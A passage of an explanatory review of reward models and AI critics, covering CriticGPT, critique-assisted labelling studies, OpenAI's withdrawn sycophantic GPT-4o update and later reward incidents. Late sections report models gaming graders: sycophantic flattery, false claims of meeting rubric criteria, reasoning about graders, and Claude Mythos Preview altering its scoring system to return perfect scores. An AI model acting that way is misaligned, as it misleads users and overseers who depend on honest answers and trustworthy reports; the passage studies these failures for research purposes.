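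Other contractors started from a critique by CriticGPT, which they could edit. They often deleted comments but seldom added any. The resulting critiques covered serious problems much more fully than those by people working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, they covered serious problems no more fully but contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks. Raters preferred the joint critiques to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for CriticGPT alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

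In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, people rechecked the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating, compared with 6% when a second rater checked "flawless" answers without a critique. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Some raters may also have lowered a rating because the critique persuaded them, and the test did not include planted errors that would have revealed this.

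### A reward model that scores critiques

Unusually, the reward model used to train CriticGPT scores critiques. McAleese and colleagues trained it to predict contractors' overall ratings, then used PPO to train CriticGPT to write critiques that score well. A simple extrapolation suggests that ordinary ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT.

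The trained critic was cautious, though. On natural bugs, it made fewer false claims than ChatGPT but could also miss more serious problems. To get longer critiques without losing too much accuracy, the team used the reward model again in a search called Force Sampling Beam Search:

1. The system forces the critic to start quoting a new part of the program, and samples four continuations.
2. The reward model scores them, and the system keeps the best two.
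3. The system forces another quotation after each of these and samples four continuations of each, repeating until it has done four rounds.

The first round produces 4 critiques and the other three produce 8 each, for a total of 28. The system picks the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}.$$

A larger λ favours longer critiques. Suppose one critique scores 1.2 and quotes two passages, while another scores 0.8 and quotes four. Adding λ for each quoted passage gives totals of 1.4 and 1.2 when λ is 0.1, so the shorter critique wins. When λ is 0.3, the totals are 1.8 and 2.0, and the longer one wins. The team used four settings, which gave averages of two to five quoted passages. Longer critiques caught more serious problems but also contained more invented problems and nitpicks. People editing CriticGPT's critiques balanced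 these better than the search did at any setting.

The same search also made ordinary ChatGPT's critiques more complete, but they never became as precise as CriticGPT's. A good reward model can therefore pick out better critiques, but only if the critic is able to write them. This is evidence that a reward model can improve critiques when it is good at judging critiques, which a model that ranks answers well has not necessarily learned to do.

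McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would help raters most. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI later approached the question for a code reviewer that its engineers use. They weigh the expected saving from a correct comment against the effort of checking it and the harm of a false alarm. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, any comment takes five minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment that is 50% likely to be right saves 20 minutes on average (30 − 5 − 5). One that is 10% likely to be right loses 8 minutes (6 − 5 − 9). A correct remark about a typo that saves only three minutes also loses time, because it takes five minutes to check.

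OpenAI accepted that its AI code reviewer would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests the comments were often useful, but it doesn't show they were right, because programmers may change code just to satisfy a reviewer.

### Critiques when the task is to choose

Finding more flaws does not necessarily help people choose the better of two answers, which is the choice that preference labels record. Saunders and colleagues first asked labellers to make this choice, and treated the combined judgement of five unassisted people as correct. A single labeller was significantly more accurate with critiques written by people, but model critiques produced only small improvements that could have been chance. The team then switched to having labellers list flaws.

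McAleese and colleagues got a similar result with difficult programming problems. Contractors saw two solutions, only one of which passed the tests, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to choose and could not run the code. The critiques did not help significantly. The team had to sample many solutions to find problems that were hard enough, and the critic could not spot the bugs in the incorrect solutions. The critic was an early version without the search and made only one attempt per solution, so the result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with more computation. But both teams had clearer success with finding flaws than with choosing between answers, and neither tested whether training a policy on critique-assisted labels improved it.

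### When the critique is wrong

More recently, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied what happens when an AI gives bad advice. They had people check facts in 1,918 sentences by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of them, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The team used these 280 sentences to test nine forms of AI assistance against no assistance.

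The form of AI help closest to a critique with a verdict gave the AI's evidence, its reasoning about each claim and its judgement. When the AI was right, this raised people's accuracy from 71% to about 85%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, and overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Losses can easily cancel gains here, since a 14-point gain on 60% of sentences is offset by a 21-point loss on the other 40%.

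Showing people only search results and quotations from web pages worked better, raising overall accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, and people did no worse when the AI was wrong. This was the only one of the nine forms of assistance with a significant benefit (p = 0.023), which could be luck given the number of comparisons. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made people less accurate. Assistance that helps beginners may harm the experienced raters who label much of a developer's data.

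Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people on questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. A participant who always accepted its answer would therefore score 75%, a baseline that many studies of assistance leave out. Some participants read arguments for both possible answers before talking to the model. This helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. Giving people time to check answers is not enough if they mainly look for support for what they have already read.

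A critic's good record may make its mistakes more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people received advice from a language model or another person arguing for either a right or a wrong answer. A helpful track record made the language model more persuasive but had no such effect for human advisers. Arguing for the right answer gave human advisers a clearer advantage than it gave the model. If the same holds for critiques, a more accurate critic will mislead people less often, but they will be less likely to notice when it does.

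Hearing opposing arguments may offer people some protection against being misled. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known science and technology. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, who argued for the true claim in some runs and the false one in others, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the groups started at different levels of accuracy. Debate also differs from critique because each side defends its own claim. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, showing people two opposing AI outputs prevented over-reliance but did not make them more accurate.

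Critiques may also make judges' ratings less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small trial in which four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but if sharing a critique does make ratings more similar, high agreement between assisted raters would be weak evidence that their labels are correct.

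In a field experiment at a Swedish software company, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers mostly preferred AI-led reviews, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Some participants in the fact-checking study were less accurate with AI help than without it, so studies need to measure accuracy separately from preference.

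### Has the gap closed?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2022 gap measurement on current models. McAleese and colleagues tried a version of it in 2024, training classifiers to detect whether a bug had been inserted into a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. The classifiers' scores also poorly predicted how well the critics did. The team concluded that a classifier was not a good measure of a model's knowledge, and left the question open.

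The nearest recent evidence concerns faulty questions rather than faulty answers. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) describes a problem in which the amounts of yarn that a knitter used contradict each other. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the contradiction in its reasoning but did not mention it in its answer, so a user who saw only the answer would not know that anything was wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini did the same. Better instructions or training might close this gap, since it is between what a model writes in its reasoning and what it tells the user. The 2022 gap could also include things the model can't put into words.

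Newer critics can also detect an error without explaining it well. In one example from Xi and colleagues, a critic trained only to judge whether answers were right spotted the error but gave such poor advice that the revised answer was also wrong. A person reading that critique might still have known to distrust the original answer.

The experiments suggest that more capable models are better at both detecting and describing flaws. They do not show that improving one skill improves the other, because none of them gave people critiques from reward models that differed only in label accuracy. The 2022 results came from models that had only learned to imitate human critiques, and the 2024 results came from short programs, so the measured benefits are poor guides to how much current critics help people. Today's critics can find errors that those models would have missed, but they also review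 work that is much harder for a person to check than a paragraph-long summary, and the people reading their critiques have not improved at the same rate.

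## What developers report about reward models in deployed systems

Most of the experiments above used small policies that only the research team used. Developers of widely used systems train with many reward signals at once and publish little about them. A few have explained how a reward signal changed a released model's behaviour, or how they use generative reward models in large training runs. Their accounts cover systems with millions of users, but readers can seldom separate the effect of one reward signal from the effects of other changes.

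### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the fullest account of the episode, reports that besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them into impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI regarded this as a safety problem, partly because many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* links sycophancy to answers that exploit quirks in human evaluators instead of improving.

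OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it individually. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

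The checks before release mostly looked good:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in conversation | Some said that it felt slightly off |
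| Sycophancy evaluation | None in the release process | – |

Some expert testers were worried about the model's tone and style, but their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

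OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and to change its training methods and system prompts to discourage sycophancy. In its later account, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new versions early. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B results were good.

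### What the good scores missed

The offline evaluations did not predict the model's sycophancy because none of them measured it. A model can do well in mathematics, coding and general chat and still agree with a user who is making a serious mistake. Adding more questions of the same kinds would have made the scores more precise without revealing the problem.

The A/B test had a different weakness, because one of its measures, the thumbs rating, was also the basis of the new reward signal. An update trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, even if its advice is no better. The experts' impressions were the only evidence against release, and they turned out to be right. But OpenAI does not say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that caused no trouble, so we can't judge from this episode how reliable such impressions are.

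It is also unclear whether an inaccurate reward model caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI published no accuracy figures for the old or new signals and did not say whether it trained a reward model to predict the user ratings or used them in some other way. The change in weights alone could have changed the behaviour, even if neither signal became less accurate. For example, a frank answer might score 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback makes up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.80 to 0.66. If feedback makes up half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65.

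A more accurate reward model might have made the problem worse. If people tend to reward agreement, a reward model that predicts their ratings better will also favour agreement more consistently. It would match the labels well, but the labels record whether users were pleased, and users can be pleased with bad advice. The case also resembles overoptimisation, but OpenAI did not publish measurements of reward and quality throughout training, so it is unclear whether stopping earlier would have helped.

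### A reward that favoured goblins

A year later, OpenAI traced an odder habit to a specific reward. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. No evaluation had flagged the habit. OpenAI first investigated it after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for them to be included in the investigation.

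The habit was concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, almost 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for playful language, which explained some of this. To find other causes, OpenAI compared outputs for the same training task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

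That reward applied only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI also found many examples containing the words in the data it used to train GPT-5.5 by imitation. OpenAI's explanation is that the reward made the words more common, some of the model's outputs became training examples, and those examples made the words more common still.

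OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction against the habit to Codex, its coding agent.

This is better evidence about a reward signal than the GPT-4o account, because OpenAI compared the scores of outputs for the same task and identified which reward favoured the words. However, OpenAI did not report retraining a model without that reward. The 76.2% figure measures how widespread the preference was, but not how large. A small bonus for a harmless word would rarely change which of two answers ranks first, so a benchmark of label accuracy could easily miss it. Such small advantages can still accumulate over many reinforcement learning updates.

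A reward's effects do not always spread this way. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which RLHF corrected a misaligned model's behaviour in chat but not in programming. Developers therefore have to test behaviour both where they applied a reward and where they did not.

### Policies that judge their own answers

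Some developers of large open-weight models now use the policy itself as a generative reward model. Moonshot AI did this in 2025 with Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the report on a later version, calls the method a self-critique rubric reward. It applies to tasks that can't be checked automatically, such as creative writing. K2 writes several answers to a prompt, then acts as the critic and compares them in pairs against written criteria. The resulting ranking supplies the reward.

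Some of the criteria apply generally, such as being clear and relevant, keeping a conversation flowing and staying objective. People write others for particular kinds of instruction. Two further rules are meant to prevent reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task better. An answer must not open by complimenting the user or the question, which is one of the simplest forms of flattery. It also must not explain why it is a good answer, so that the policy can't try to persuade the judge.

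Moonshot first trained the critic on preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic with K2's latest answers to tasks that a program could check, so that the critic's training kept up with changes in K2's outputs. Moonshot also expects that training the critic to recognise correct answers will improve its judgement of answers to subjective tasks. This is plausible, but it can't be tested from K2's overall results.

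Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may sound more certain than it should, because the rules discourage disclaimers and hedging and reward a single clear answer when the user asks for a recommendation. A more accurate judge would not help here either, because the criteria themselves penalise hedging even when it is justified.

In July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on a public chatbot leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind votes. This shows that a model trained with its own judgements can please people, but the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the self-critique reward, because K2's data, size and other training also affected the votes.

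For K2.5, Moonshot extended generative reward models from chat to agents that write code, search for information or produce finished documents and designs. The reward models supplement automatic checks by scoring qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and appearance. *Kimi K2.5* says that using several alternative rubrics helps prevent reward hacking, but gives no figures for the effect.

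According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek no longer uses scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the policy grades outputs using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains its judging along with its other abilities. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust and says the method needs very few human annotations, but it publishes no measurements to support either claim. It also trained more than ten specialist models and then trained one final model on their output probabilities, which makes it even harder to connect the released model's behaviour to a particular judge.

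Neither company's description of its judge mentions checking the written reasons. A policy that grades its own answers may also miss the faults it missed when writing them, especially when few human labels are available to correct it.

### Signs of gaming

Moonshot's rule against self-justification addresses a failure that *OPD Before RL* (2026) observed in a research experiment. The researchers trained a policy on scores from a language model that graded answers against a rubric. During training, the policy's answers increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when a requested derivation or explanation was missing. At step 600, all eight sampled answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts. Some may have deserved them, but the rubric score no longer separated better answers from worse ones on those prompts. To correct for the false claims, the researchers had a judge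 regrade suspicious answers and quote the text that met each criterion.

Moonshot used a similar safeguard when training K2 to follow instructions. It added a check for answers containing false claims of having met a requirement, but did not publish how often the check found any.

Longer answers can also score higher on rubrics because they have more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) corrects for this on HealthBench, a test that grades answers about health against rubrics. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, while longer answers lose 2.99 points for each additional 500 characters and shorter ones gain points at the same rate.

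| Model | Average length in characters | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

Correcting for length moves Astra from third place to first, so the correction can decide which model looks best. Training a policy on uncorrected rubric scores would encourage longer answers. But these are evaluation scores, so they don't show that any of the models learned to write longer answers to get higher grades.

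OpenAI's system card also measures "verbalized metagaming", in which a model discusses in its written reasoning how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. This became slightly more common during Astra's training, though the increase varied between datasets. A model can think about a grader without exploiting it, and OpenAI does not specify in the card which graders in those datasets were learned models. The measure also misses shortcuts that a model takes without mentioning them in its reasoning. The Gemini 4 Argon report includes an example of this, involving a penalty that Google accidentally applied to written reasoning.

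OpenAI has described a more direct test for whether a model follows its grader. Researchers train the model on documents saying that the grader rewards one thing, such as a particular coding style, while the user or developer wants the opposite, and then observe which preference the model follows. Without that conflict, a model might adopt the grader's style only because it assumes the user wants it too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 trained to exploit rewards followed the grader's preference more than the unmodified models did. The increase was much larger for gpt-oss-120b. Those versions were trained on automatically checked rewards, so the result doesn't establish how often ordinary training against a reward model has the same effect.

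Many reported cases of reward hacking do not involve a learned grader. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists two cases in which the model altered the scoring system so that it always returned perfect scores. A better reward model would not prevent this, because Mythos Preview bypassed the grader instead of fooling it.

### What the reports leave out

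Even a long system card may contain little about rewards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes Astra's better alignment to improvements ranging from its pre-training data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". The overview doesn't explain what changed in the grading, and the system card's section on training doesn't describe the reward signals.

OpenAI measured the improvement on 54,218 simulated coding tasks, in which its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it was aware of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, but the gap in flags remained when OpenAI excluded tasks with such signs. These results don't show how much of the improvement came from better grading. To find out, OpenAI would have to train Astra again with the old grading and everything else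 unchanged, as researchers have done with much smaller policies. It has published no such run for Astra or for the GPT-4o update.

Developers also choose which results to publish and how to calculate them. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a note saying that the launch scores are the highest at any effort level. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran the evaluations.

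Publicly known failures are also an unusual sample. Users had complained about GPT-4o's flattery and GPT-5.1's overfamiliar tone before OpenAI explained the causes. If a reward signal made answers slightly less honest in a way that people enjoyed, few users would complain and A/B results might improve, so the developer would have less reason to investigate.
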